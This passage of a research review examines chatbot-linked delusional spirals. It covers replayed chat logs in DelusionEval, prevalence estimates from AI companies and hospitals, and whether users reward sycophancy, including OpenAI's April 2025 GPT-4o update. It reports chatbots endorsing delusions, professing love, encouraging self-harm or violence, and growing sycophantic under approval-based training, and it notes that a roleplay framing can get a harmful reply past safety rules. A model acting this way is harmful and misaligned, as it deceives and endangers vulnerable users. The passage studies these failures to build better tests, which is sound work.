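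The result shows that these messages are more common in long conversations, since at a given relative point, say halfway through, a longer remainder means a longer conversation overall. Declarations of love may prolong a conversation, or people who are already attached may both talk longer and talk of love. Moore and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities. Even without a causal link, the pattern matters for a company that treats continued use as approval, because such replies would tend to appear in the conversations it counts as successes.

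Two researchers read every user message that Gemini had flagged as suicidal or violent, and kept 69 suicidal and 82 violent messages. After the suicidal messages, the chatbot acknowledged the user's pain in 66.2% of cases, discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4%, and encouraged or enabled self-harm in 9.9%. After the violent messages, it discouraged violence in 16.7% of cases and encouraged or enabled it in 33.3%. One passage of the paper gives 17% for encouragement, but this looks like an error, since the introduction and the later summary both give a third.

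These numbers come from very few people. Only three users wrote five or more suicidal messages, and only two wrote five or more violent ones. The one-third figure is also uncertain because the full manual check covered only the users' messages, not the chatbot's replies, and in the smaller check a majority of human reviewers confirmed only three of the ten replies that Gemini had flagged as facilitating violence.

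One user wanted to kill people at an AI company that he believed had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he first try to resurrect her, and that if he still wanted to burn them afterward, he should "do it with her beside you". The only one of the researchers' summaries that fits him describes a user who died by suicide while messaging with the chatbot. A testbed that filters out such exchanges as too extreme would exclude behavior that occurred in real chats.

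### Newer models on the same histories

Most of these conversations were with models that their maker has since replaced. For *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) replayed parts of the logs to 16 language models, some in more than one reasoning setting, to see how newer models would respond. They used 589 different excerpts of up to 20 messages each, drawn from the conversations of 18 of the users. At every user message in an excerpt, the model received the real conversation up to that point and wrote the next reply. GPT-5.1 then judged whether the reply showed the behavior for which the researchers had chosen the excerpt.

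The table shows how often selected models did three of the 16 things tested.

| Source of the replies | Endorsed a delusion | Expressed romantic interest | Discouraged self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbots in the logs | 85.4% | 90.8% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4o, run again | 36.7% | 50.0% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 21.1% | 70.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 31.1% | 47.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 59.2% | 37.4% |
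| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 71.9% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.0% | 10.7% | 5.7% |

The first row is much worse than the original chatbots' usual behavior. Suppose a chatbot endorses a delusion in three replies out of ten, and which three is partly chance. In a long log, a few ten-reply stretches will contain seven or eight such replies. If a researcher picks those stretches and asks the same chatbot to answer again, the rate will fall back toward three in ten, even though the chatbot has not improved.

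For each behavior, the researchers started with the 10% of stretches in which it was most frequent, widened the search for rare behaviors, and checked by hand that the examples were clear. This selection suits a test of dangerous moments, but the original replies score high because of how the stretches were chosen. The chatbots endorsed a delusion in 29.4% of messages across the full logs and in 85.4% of messages within the chosen stretches.

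Rerunning GPT-4o gives a fairer baseline than its original replies. Averaged over four kinds of delusional content, including metaphysical talk, the original replies scored 86.2%, the new GPT-4o replies scored 50.3%, and replies from GPT-5.4, from March 2026, scored 15.6%. About half of the apparent improvement therefore comes from rerunning GPT-4o, without any newer model. The remaining gap of 34.7 percentage points is still large, and GPT-5.4 still scores lower than the rerun GPT-4o when the researchers leave out any one user.

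Even this comparison is imperfect, because at least some of the drop between the two GPT-4o figures may be real. The researchers reran a version from November 2024 without ChatGPT's memory or hidden instructions, and the version the users talked to may have been more agreeable. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, found that models tested through the programming interface, as in DelusionEval, behaved very differently from the same company's chat product. They also found that ChatGPT-5 reinforced delusions less than ChatGPT-4o in the chat product, so the improvement is not limited to laboratory tests.

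However, newer models are not reliably safer. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 produced more delusional content than the older GPT-4 Turbo, and Grok 4.20 still endorsed delusions in 62.3% of its replies. Model size does not reliably predict safety either. The small Qwen model rarely endorsed a delusion, so a safety test that measured only delusions would rank it among the best, but it discouraged self-harm even less often than the original chatbots did.

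In its written reasoning, a larger Qwen model often classified the conversation as fiction or roleplay, which is one way a harmful reply can get past a safety rule. When a user wanted to travel the world telling people about the model's "inception", it reasoned that it should not claim sentience in a scientific sense but that within the narrative it was "alive" through her love. It then answered in character, calling her "my love" and declaring that it was born for this mission. One participant in the original study started out writing fiction with a chatbot and came to believe that it was a sentient version of a character, so the distinction between roleplay and belief may not protect the user.

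GPT-5.4's rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1% when it received an additional 350 earlier messages. The judge scored every turn in the stretch, so some of these failures may be replies to messages that did not mention suicide. The main analysis included only conversations long enough to supply the extra messages, so the two rates come from partly different sets of conversations, drawn from at most six users.

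The researchers repeated the analysis of delusional content and discouragement of violence using the same conversations at each length. They also estimated the effect of length while controlling for how often earlier replies had shown the same behavior. With that control, each additional 100 messages raised delusional content by about 4 percentage points and lowered discouragement of harm by about 4. They found no clear effect on sycophancy. The exact size of these effects is uncertain, but a chatbot that passes a 20-message test may still fail a user who has written several hundred messages.

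### Why a replay cannot stand in for a user

Real chat logs, unlike simulated users, leave no doubt that a person would write such things. But the person in a log cannot react to a new reply. In one log, a user told the chatbot, "I told you originally I would make you feel things." GPT-5.4 agreed and wrote that the user had made it feel what it means to be reset. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini answered that it has no feelings or inner experience in the human sense.

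The replay cannot show whether the second answer would have ended the fantasy or led the user to argue, or to rephrase the question until a better answer came, as some people in the reported cases did. At the next step, the model receives the original transcript again, including the old chatbot's reply and the user's response to it. A model that would have calmed the user down at the third message still has to answer the tenth message from someone another chatbot has encouraged for nine messages.

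The replay can make a model look worse than it is, because its own replies might never have brought the user to that point. Moore, Mock and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that the old replies in the transcript may pull the new model toward the same style. The replay could also make a model look better than it is. If the model flatters the user in a new way that works better than GPT-4o's, the recorded user's later messages will not change to show the harm.

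Recorded chats are of limited use for evaluating a finished model and unsuitable for training one for approval. That training needs the user's response to the reply the policy has just given, but a recording contains only the user's response to the reply GPT-4o gave months earlier. Researchers could have a language model score each new reply, but the score would reflect that model's judgment, not the user's. They also couldn't observe feedback tampering, in which the policy gradually changes what the user wants, because the policy's replies can't change what comes next in the transcript.

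Recorded chat histories can still give a simulation a realistic starting point, and Moore and colleagues suggest using their findings to build such tests. But once the chatbot gives a new reply, a simulated user has to respond, and researchers must again judge whether its reactions are believable.

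## How common is extreme susceptibility, and who shows it?

The reported cases and chat logs cannot show how many people are as susceptible as Allan Brooks or Eugene Torres. The best available estimates come from two AI companies, which ran classifiers over their users' conversations, and two hospital systems, where researchers searched patients' records. None of these estimates is a count of delusional spirals specifically.

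### The estimates and their denominators

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analyzed 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chat service, from December 12 to 19, 2025. Two of the four authors work for Anthropic. A small language model screened out conversations of little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, graded the rest on several scales from "none" to "severe". On the scale for "reality distortion potential", a conversation is severe if the chatbot confirms a delusional belief or provides fabricated information. On the scale for user vulnerability, "severe" means the user is in an acute crisis or in danger.

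They also counted "actualized" reality distortion, meaning conversations in which the user appeared to adopt a false belief, for example by telling the chatbot "you've opened my eyes" or ending a relationship because of that belief. They looked for this in both moderate and severe conversations, so not all actualized cases are severe.

The most widely repeated figure comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The company estimated that around 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* applied this rate to roughly 800 million weekly users and got about 560,000 people.

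Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard searched the records of nearly 54,000 patients of psychiatric services in one Danish region. They looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty common misspellings in more than ten million clinical notes (Petrova, 2026, *AI and mental health*). The search found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two of the researchers read these notes and identified 38 patients whose chatbot use might have harmed them. The possible harm was worsening delusions in 11 of these patients, suicidal thoughts or self-injury in six, and a worsening eating disorder in five.

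Bergson and colleagues ran a similar search at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee and published the results in JAMA Psychiatry on October 7, 2026. According to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026), they found 28 patients with psychosis linked to chatbot use among 215,712 people who had received mental health care there.

| Setting and period | What counts as a case | Result | Denominator |
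|---|---|---|---|
| Claude.ai, December 12–19, 2025 | Severe reality distortion potential | 0.076% | Conversations |
| Claude.ai, same week | Actualized reality distortion | 0.048% | Conversations |
| Claude.ai, same week | Severe user vulnerability | About 1 in 300 | Conversations |
| ChatGPT, estimate of October 2025 | Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | Users active in a given week |
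| ChatGPT, same estimate | Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.01% | Messages |
| Central Denmark Region, September 2022 to June 2025 | Chatbot use possibly harmful in any way | 38 patients (0.07%) | Psychiatric patients |
| Central Denmark Region, same period | Delusions possibly worse through chatbot use | 11 patients (0.02%) | Psychiatric patients |
| Vanderbilt, December 2022 to April 2026 | Psychosis linked to chatbot use | 28 patients (0.013%) | Mental health patients |

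### Why the percentages are not comparable

The two 0.07% figures in the table match by coincidence. OpenAI's estimate covers the general public in a single week and includes people whose illness is unrelated to chatbots. The Danish figure covers psychiatric patients over almost three years and includes eating disorders.

The share of conversations affected can differ widely from the share of users affected, even in the same population. Suppose a thousand people each hold ten conversations in a week, except for one man in a delusional spiral who holds a hundred. He is 0.1% of the users. If a classifier flags all his conversations, they make up about 1% of the total, but if it flags only one, the share is about 0.01%. OpenAI's two figures differ by a factor of seven, as we would expect if affected users wrote as much as everyone else and showed signs of illness in about one message out of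 seven.

The rate also depends on what else people use the product for. Software development accounted for about 40% of the Claude.ai conversations, and less than 1% of these coding conversations had moderate or severe potential for any of the harms that Sharma and colleagues studied. The share was about 8% for conversations about relationships and lifestyle. A chatbot that behaved like Claude but attracted fewer programmers would therefore have a higher overall rate.

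A weekly figure also doesn't show how many people are affected over a year. If the same chronically ill people appear in OpenAI's count every week, the yearly share is still 0.07%. If instead each person has a single episode of about three weeks, as Brooks did, new people keep replacing the old ones, and the yearly share is roughly 1%.

The two companies also measured different sides of the conversation. OpenAI looked for signs of illness in the user, while the severe category for Claude depends on what the chatbot did. That category therefore leaves out deluded users whom the chatbot corrected, and it includes fabricated information unrelated to delusions. The distortions were most often about what another person thinks or feels, such as whether an ex-partner is a narcissist. Only some of these conversations resemble Brooks's.

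This difference matters for a testbed because a susceptible person may never show their susceptibility with a chatbot that doesn't reinforce distorted beliefs. The Claude figures cover only how often one company's models set off or confirmed such a belief in one week. A policy trained more strongly for user approval might draw the same reaction from more people.

A testbed also needs to represent the people who give ratings, who may differ from users in general. Sharma and colleagues separately examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for harm rose over the year, sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. Users gave these interactions a thumbs up more often than average. The share might have risen because more of the raters were vulnerable, because users had become more willing to disclose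 their troubles, or because newer models behaved worse. The data cannot separate these explanations.

### False positives when the condition is rare

Sharma and colleagues compared Opus 4.5's grades with human labels and found that over 95% were within one level of the human label. This is a lenient test for the severe category, because a severe grade from the model and a moderate one from the human count as agreement. The screening model kept almost 90% of the conversations that had moderate or severe potential or an equally serious warning sign, so the published rates also miss some cases. The researchers warn against treating the rates as precise.

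OpenAI reports that clinicians agreed with one another 71–77% of the time when judging whether the chatbot's replies were desirable. That agreement does not show how well the company can identify users in a psychotic episode. OpenAI does acknowledge the main difficulty, which is that even an accurate test for a rare disease can flag more healthy people than sick ones.

A made-up example shows why. Suppose that one user in 10,000 is in a psychotic episode, and that a classifier detects 90% of such users and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. Among a million users, 100 are ill, and the classifier catches 90 of them. It also flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 who are well. Only about 8% of the users it flags are ill, even though it classifies 99.9% of all users correctly. A researcher who counted every flagged user as ill would report almost eleven times the true rate.

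The same arithmetic can be reversed to estimate the true share of ill users from the share flagged. If p is the true share of users who are ill, s the share of ill users the classifier detects, and f the share of healthy users it wrongly flags, then the share it flags is r = ps + (1 − p)f, which gives p = (r − f)/(s − f). If r is OpenAI's 0.07% and s is 90%, the true share is 0.078% with no false positives, 0.044% when f is 0.03%, and 0.011% when f is 0.06%. If f were 0.07%, false positives would account for the entire figure. OpenAI gives neither s nor f with its estimate and does not say whether it corrected for them.

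An error rate this low is hard to achieve. Moore and colleagues checked Gemini's labels against human judgments on randomly chosen messages. Gemini wrongly flagged at least 24 of the 255 messages in which most of the human raters saw no match, or about 9%. In ordinary traffic, where perhaps one user in a thousand or fewer is affected, the same error rate would produce far more false flags than real cases.

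### What the hospital counts miss

There are fewer false alarms in hospital records about whether a person is ill, because a clinician has seen the patient, but the records include the chatbot only if someone mentions it and someone else writes it down. Petrova notes that staff in the Danish system do not routinely ask about chatbots. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the study, calls its cases "the tip of the iceberg" in Aarhus University's *New research*. The search would also have missed any note that mentioned only a rival product by name. No hospital search can find someone like Brooks, who was not a psychiatric patient during his spiral.

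John Torous, a Harvard psychiatrist, told the Harvard Gazette that he expected a wave of such patients after reading the news, but it never came. The Vanderbilt researchers, by contrast, began their search because clinicians there had noticed more patients with delusions about AI. Both observations fit the Vanderbilt numbers. The 28 patients found in over three years amount to less than one a month at a large medical center, so a psychiatrist could easily go a year without meeting one.

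Surveys of clinicians give much larger percentages. Hindustan Times' *The three chatbot behaviors that can drive humans to delusional thinking* cites an American Psychological Association survey of more than 1,200 psychologists, 15% of whom reported that patients had developed distorted thinking or delusions. But the 15% is a share of psychologists, not patients. If every psychologist saw forty patients a year and those 15% each had one such patient, fewer than 0.4% of patients would be affected. "Distorted thinking" is also a looser standard than psychosis.

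Together, the estimates suggest that only a few users in ten thousand show signs of a severe reaction in a given week, though the true number could plausibly be several times smaller or larger. In one experiment by Williams and colleagues, 2% of the simulated users were gameable, a share almost thirty times OpenAI's figure. The comparison is loose because "gameable" covers far more people than those at risk of psychosis.

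### Who is affected

Sharma and colleagues graded conversations on four "amplifying factors", which are features of the user's side that they expected to accompany harm. Authority projection means the user treats the chatbot as a superior guide, and in severe cases says things like "I submit to your wisdom completely". Attachment is a strong emotional bond with the chatbot, which in the most severe cases becomes part of the user's identity. Dependency means the user has trouble functioning without the chatbot. Vulnerability covers mental health crises, isolation and upheavals such as bereavement.

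For all four factors, conversations with higher grades tended to have more potential for harm and more signs that it had occurred. Authority projection and attachment were most strongly associated with harm that had occurred. Vulnerability was the factor most often graded severe. That grade includes people leaving a violent partner or facing a medical emergency, so most of the one in 300 are probably in no danger of a delusional spiral.

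These findings are weaker than a doctor's list of risk factors. The same model graded the user's attachment and the chatbot's distortions from the same transcript, so an alarming conversation may have raised both grades. The spiral may also cause the user's attachment. Sharma and colleagues saw each conversation in isolation, so they could not tell what the user was like beforehand.

In the conversations with marked dependency, about a quarter of the users had no working support from other people, while most had some support with gaps. In the conversations with moderate or severe reality distortion potential, most users contributed to the distortions by seeking confirmation and building on the chatbot's replies, and few tested the belief against anything outside the chat. Some asked "am I crazy?" and took the chatbot's answer as proof that they were not.

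Kommersant's *Как прошло исследование о влиянии ИИ на психику* (2026) reports that the researchers examined 187 episodes from the Vanderbilt records of 73 patients and sorted the patients into three groups. Twenty-eight had AI psychosis, another 28 had delusions about AI but no sign of having used a chatbot, and the remaining 17 had used one for neutral purposes, such as finding recipes.

Of the 28 patients with AI psychosis, 17 (61%) were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 8 of the 28 who only had delusions about AI and 3 of the 17 neutral users. The difference is large, but the groups are so small that a change of three patients would move the 61% by more than ten points. Staff may also question new patients more closely about recent habits than patients they have treated for years.

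According to Kommersant's *Исследователи в США описали влияние чат-ботов на развитие ИИ-психоза* (2026), the patients with AI psychosis were younger than the other patients but did not differ from them in hospitalizations, psychiatric medication or suicide attempts. Psychosis usually first appears in early adulthood, so they may have been younger because many were having a first episode. About two thirds of them were men, as were nearly two thirds of all 73 patients.

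Most of these patients had no earlier psychotic episode, so a researcher who wanted to simulate them could not identify them by a long psychiatric record. Julia Sheffield, one of the Vanderbilt researchers, told Psychiatric News that people in early psychosis are "hungry for answers" about the strange things they are starting to experience. This would explain why they turn to a chatbot, but it is a clinician's interpretation, not a finding from the records.

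### Does the chatbot cause the delusion?

A first episode is the first time someone is psychotic, whatever brought it on, so the 61% figure is not evidence that chatbots made healthy people psychotic. Using the typology that Torous helped devise, the Vanderbilt researchers rated the chatbot as an amplifier in 18 of the 28 cases, the object of the delusion in six, a catalyst in three and a co-author in one. The chatbot was therefore rated a catalyst for at most three of the 17 first-episode patients.

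Those three catalyst cases, and people such as Brooks and Torres who reported no earlier illness, are among the best evidence that a chatbot can induce a delusion. Individual case reports rarely settle whether the chatbot did so. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who came to a London hospital with delusions of grandeur and hallucinations. Her parents found thousands of chatbot messages that began three months earlier. The chatbot had falsely told her that someone she liked returned her feelings, and its replies about past lives suggested that she had supernatural powers.

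The order of events is consistent with the chatbot acting as a catalyst, and unlike the press cases that Morrin reviewed, this one includes hallucinations. But the girl also arrived with a low fever, a fast pulse, a week of cold symptoms and total insomnia, and confusion that came and went. A physical illness or a week without sleep can produce that clinical picture.

More clinical evidence supports the view that chatbots worsen an illness already under way. This evidence includes the 18 amplifier cases at Vanderbilt and the 11 Danish patients whose delusions seem to have grown worse. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* reports on a patient whose clinicians did not consider the chatbot the primary cause, but thought it had affected the patient's mental state and engagement with treatment. The mechanism also supports this view, since a chatbot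 that validates whatever it hears will validate a delusion.

Calling a chatbot an amplifier implies that the patient would have been less ill without it, which no record can show. The Vanderbilt team used a rating system that nobody has clinically validated. According to Aarhus University, the Danish researchers stress that they have not shown a direct causal relationship.

The distinction between inducing and worsening an illness is also not always clear. Kwame McKenzie, a psychiatric researcher in Toronto, told Știrile ProTV that people in the early stages of psychosis may be at greater risk, but that many people with pre-psychotic thinking never become psychotic. Suppose one of them becomes psychotic after months of using a flattering chatbot, but would have stayed well without it. A clinician who learned of the earlier odd thoughts might record the chatbot as an amplifier rather than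 a cause.

Ill people may also use chatbots more. A person in a manic episode sleeps little and talks a lot, and a chatbot is available all night. Torous notes that people in the reported cases often stayed up all night and withdrew from others, which can bring on psychosis in someone with a genetic predisposition. These habits can also be early symptoms. Petrova reports that 32 of the Danish patients had used chatbots in apparently constructive ways, such as learning about their symptoms, seeking informal therapy or easing loneliness, so illness gives some people a reason to start.

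*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* cites surveys that link heavier chatbot use to worse mental health, but illness could lead to use, use could lead to illness, or both. The 28 Vanderbilt patients who had delusions about AI but showed no sign of chatbot use are more informative. Their cases suggest that AI can become part of a delusion without any chatbot use, much as radio and television became part of earlier patients' delusions. A chatbot's appearance in a delusion is therefore poor evidence that it contributed to the illness.

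Timing might help separate these explanations. If chatbots only attracted people who were already ill, it should make little difference how agreeable a model was. Of the 28 Vanderbilt cases, 24 (86%) came after OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model known for sycophancy, in May 2024, though that period made up only about 57% of the study. But many more people were using chatbots by then, and clinicians had begun to hear about AI psychosis. Østergaard attributes part of a similar rise in Denmark to greater awareness among the staff who write the notes.

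The evidence best supports the view that chatbots sometimes worsen an existing or emerging illness. Some of the association almost certainly arises because illness leads people to use chatbots more. It is possible but unproven that chatbots also induce illness in previously healthy people. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, is more cautious, arguing that existing reports can suggest mechanisms but cannot establish that chatbots cause or even exacerbate psychosis. Jared Moore, who led the chat log study, told Futurism that chatbots "seem to encourage, or at least play a role in" the spirals.

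Whether illness or chatbot use came first matters less for a testbed than for a lawsuit. If ill people use chatbots more than others do, they make up a larger share of conversations than of the population, and a policy trained on user feedback will encounter them more often. The cause matters more for how a simulated user should change. If chatbots only worsen existing delusions, simulated users should start with the delusion or something close to it, but if chatbots can induce delusions, some simulated users should start with none.

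Better evidence would require dated chat logs from patients whom psychiatrists had assessed, and a comparison with equally heavy users who stayed well. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* describes a planned study with Stanford that would supply the logs, but not the comparison, by reviewing the chats of patients with mental illness. Østergaard has proposed controlled experiments that vary a chatbot's behavior and measure the effect on patients' symptoms.

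## Do users in a spiral reward the chatbot for it?

A user harmed by a chatbot affects its later training only by giving a signal that the company counts as approval, such as a thumbs up, a preference for one reply over another, or continued use. A man who comes to believe he has broken modern cryptography, but never rates a reply and soon stops using the product, does not train the chatbot to favor what it told him. The best evidence of such approval concerns ratings, though it comes from anonymous users and study participants, not from the people in the known cases.

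### Thumbs up for distorted conversations

Claude.ai users can press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, which sends the conversation to Anthropic anonymously. Sharma and colleagues examined 563,612 rated interactions from October 2024 to November 2025, and 79.8% of the ratings were thumbs up.

They compared this baseline with the ratings of conversations that had moderate or severe potential for one of three harms: reality distortion, "value judgment distortion" and "action distortion". In value judgment distortion, the user hands moral questions to the chatbot, for example by asking whether he is a good person. In action distortion, the chatbot makes the user's personal decisions or writes messages for him to send. All three groups of conversations had a higher share of thumbs up than the baseline. Because the baseline was almost 80%, the difference cannot be more than about 20 percentage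 points.

Timing may account for part of the difference. The overall share of thumbs up rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later, and conversations with potential for harm became more common over the same period. If all of these conversations had come from the months with the highest approval, they would have scored 83.7%, almost 4 points above the baseline, even if users rated them like any other conversation. Sharma and colleagues found a consistent pattern across subject areas, but this does not rule out an effect of timing.

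The ratings apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more honest reply. A woman who asks about her marriage may like the chatbot's patience and sympathy, and might have been just as happy if it had also questioned her account. Sharma and colleagues conclude only that if users had noticed the distortion and disliked it, the ratings should have shown it. That is enough to show that a company can't rely on thumbs-down ratings to detect the problem.

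Most of these conversations were probably not delusional spirals. In the December 2025 sample of ordinary traffic, Anthropic found moderate potential for reality distortion in about 1 conversation in 245 and severe potential in about 1 in 1,300, so severe cases were about 16% of the two combined. If the rated conversations had a similar mix, the result mostly reflects milder cases, such as a chatbot endorsing a questionable belief. Users could have rated the severe cases quite differently without changing the average much.

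### Ratings after a false belief or a regretted action

Conversations in which the user appeared to have adopted a false belief are closer to the known cases. Sharma and colleagues found that these also received a higher share of thumbs up than the baseline. But the share was well below the baseline when users appeared to have acted against their own values or accepted moral judgments that were not really theirs. The result for moral judgments may rest on few conversations, since the researchers found no such case among the 1.5 million from December.

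In its summary, Anthropic writes that people "continued to rate their conversations favorably" after taking on a false belief and seeming to act on it. The researchers had only single conversations and did not follow the same users over time, though this wording could suggest they did. The category also includes users who expressed a new belief without acting on it.

Both results partly reflect how the researchers identified these conversations. They often recognized a regretted action by a complaint such as "you made me do stupid things", and a user who writes that is likely to press thumbs down. They recognized an adopted belief partly by enthusiastic remarks, such as "thank you for saving the day Claude", which tend to go with a thumbs up. A user who quietly adopted a false belief and disliked the conversation would have been harder to detect.

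Even so, the result links apparent false beliefs to user ratings, which the press cases do not. In August 2025, about 1% of the rated interactions sampled (roughly 430 of 42,857) showed signs that the user had adopted a false belief. At least some people who seem to have taken a false belief from a chatbot therefore do rate its responses, and over the whole period about four in five or more of their ratings were positive. So a simulated user is not implausible just because it is deluded and gives a high rating.

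### What a preference model favors

Ratings often influence a policy indirectly. A company can use people's choices to train a preference model to predict which replies people will prefer, then use the model's scores as the reward when it trains the policy. Sharma and colleagues tested whether one such model, trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies, would reward distortion.

The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations, each ending with a message that gave the chatbot a chance to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions. They kept the 360 that most readily drew distorting replies from a model instructed to validate users. Claude Sonnet 4.5, without those instructions, then wrote 32 replies to each. The researchers took N replies at a time and kept the one that the preference model scored highest, so a larger N gave the preference model more influence. The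 share of distorting replies hardly rose or fell as N grew, whereas it would have risen if the preference model favored distortion.

The preference model therefore neither reproduced the pattern in the thumbs data nor corrected for it. Choosing the best of 32 replies is also a mild test, because it can only select replies the policy already produces, whereas training over many rounds can make a rare reply common. The model that labeled the replies was also unreliable, and sometimes labeled two replies differently for no apparent reason.

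Examples in which the preference model scored the "wrong" reply higher show how broad the category is. A tired user who had not eaten asked the chatbot to "just decide for me". A reply telling the user to stop working and eat scored 0.838, while one that gave much the same advice but left the decision to the user scored −0.139. Other examples involve a toddler's tantrum and a roommate's late payments. Many people would consider the direct answer better in these situations, and a preference for it is weak evidence of whether the model would reward a chatbot for confirming a delusion. The 360 conversations included grandiose and persecutory beliefs, but the main result combines them with all the other topics.

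### Experiments on sycophantic advice

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether sycophancy itself raises approval, which observational ratings cannot show. Their paper, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves as a person in one of four conflicts from a Reddit forum. Forum users had judged that person to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had taken the person's side. Each participant read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of the person's behavior.

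In the third experiment, participants recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot set up to be either sycophantic or not. The sycophantic version endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do. The table shows how much sycophancy changed the average answer on a seven-point scale.

| Outcome | First experiment (804 people) | Second experiment (801 people) | Live chat (800 people) |
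|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the reply's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Intention to return for similar advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

The researchers assigned people to the two versions at random, so these differences are good evidence of cause and effect. Sycophancy made people more certain of themselves and less willing to make amends, and it led them to rate the advice more highly. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received disapproving replies apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received sycophantic ones.

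Participants often described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective" or "fair". They may have rated it highly because they thought its judgment was sound, not because they knowingly enjoyed flattery. A user in a spiral similarly takes the chatbot's agreement as evidence that he is right.

However, the experiments compared agreement only with disapproval, because Cheng and colleagues found that people often took "neutral" replies as agreement. Some of the difference in ratings may therefore come from people disliking criticism. A tactful reply that asked how the other person saw the quarrel might have scored as well as the flattering one. Each participant also saw only one version, so the ratings do not show which reply people would choose if they saw both.

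In the second experiment, a chatbot wrote every reply, but the researchers told some participants that a human had written the one they read. Participants rated the supposedly human replies more highly and trusted them more, but sycophancy influenced their judgment about equally either way. A lower rating therefore doesn't mean that a reply had less influence on what the person believes.

It is uncertain how far these results apply to spirals. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in the preprint of the same work that they chose ambiguous, fairly low-stakes conflicts so that people could change their minds and would not become distressed. Eight turns are also few compared with the several hundred messages of a long spiral. If OpenAI's weekly estimate of 0.07% applied to these participants, only about two of the 2,405 would have shown possible signs of psychosis or mania, and even extreme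 ratings from them would not have visibly changed the averages.

The experiments do show that it is common to like being agreed with. None of the personal traits the researchers tested, such as agreeableness and previous use of AI, significantly changed how much sycophancy raised people's opinion of the chatbot. A testbed in which only psychologically vulnerable users reward flattery would be unrealistic, because ordinary users do it too.

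### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, the company had decided something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday, which took about a day.

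OpenAI published two explanations. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, from April 29, the company blames too much focus on short-term feedback and promises to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), from May 2, explains that OpenAI trains a model to write replies that score higher on a combination of reward signals. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down, and it also included changes to memory and newer data. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

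As a made-up example, suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the honest reply's total is 0.8 − 0.3w and the flattering reply's total is 0.6 + 0.3w. Training favors the honest reply when w is below one third and the flattering reply when w is above it, even if the users and the main signal stay the same.

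Before the launch, OpenAI compared the update with the current version in an A/B test on a small number of users. These tests track thumbs ratings, choices between two replies and patterns of use, and the results suggested that people liked the update. OpenAI's automated evaluations also looked good. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI had no launch test for it. The company launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

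The episode is unusually direct evidence because OpenAI itself describes putting users' thumbs ratings into the reward and then letting users' approval outweigh its testers' doubts. It does not show how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings, because OpenAI changed several things at once and in neither account reports training the same model without them. OpenAI also calls its explanation an early assessment. In its first account, it describes these ratings as a normal part of its training, so earlier versions may have learned from them too.

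Events after the launch complicate the idea that users reward sycophancy. OpenAI says user feedback was among the signals it monitored in the two days before it concluded the update was a problem. Perhaps people enjoyed the flattery at first and soon tired of it, or perhaps the small test missed those who disliked it. OpenAI doesn't say who liked the update. A favorable average could mean that most users liked it a little or that a minority liked it a great deal, and a testbed would need to simulate different users in each case.

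Some users became strongly attached to GPT-4o. When OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, many of them protested, and within days the company restored it for paying subscribers. These users clearly preferred GPT-4o, but they may have valued its warmth or its writing, and the protest does not show how many of them were in a spiral.

### Why continued use is weaker evidence

The known cases provide plenty of evidence of use. Allan Brooks, for example, spent long days on ChatGPT and upgraded to a paid plan. A company that treated use as approval would conclude that he was very satisfied.

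A thumbs up expresses a judgment, even if mistaken, that the conversation was good. Continued use is harder to interpret, because someone can keep typing out of pleasure, fear, or a wish to catch the chatbot in a contradiction. When Brooks spent half an hour passing Gemini's objections to ChatGPT, each message added to his recorded use even as he was losing faith in ChatGPT. Sharma and colleagues describe dependent users who returned compulsively after saying they intended to manage on their own. High use also doesn't show which reply kept the person there, and neither do the chat logs.

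In experiments, Cheng and colleagues found that sycophancy raised people's stated intention to return by about 13%, but they did not observe whether anyone came back.

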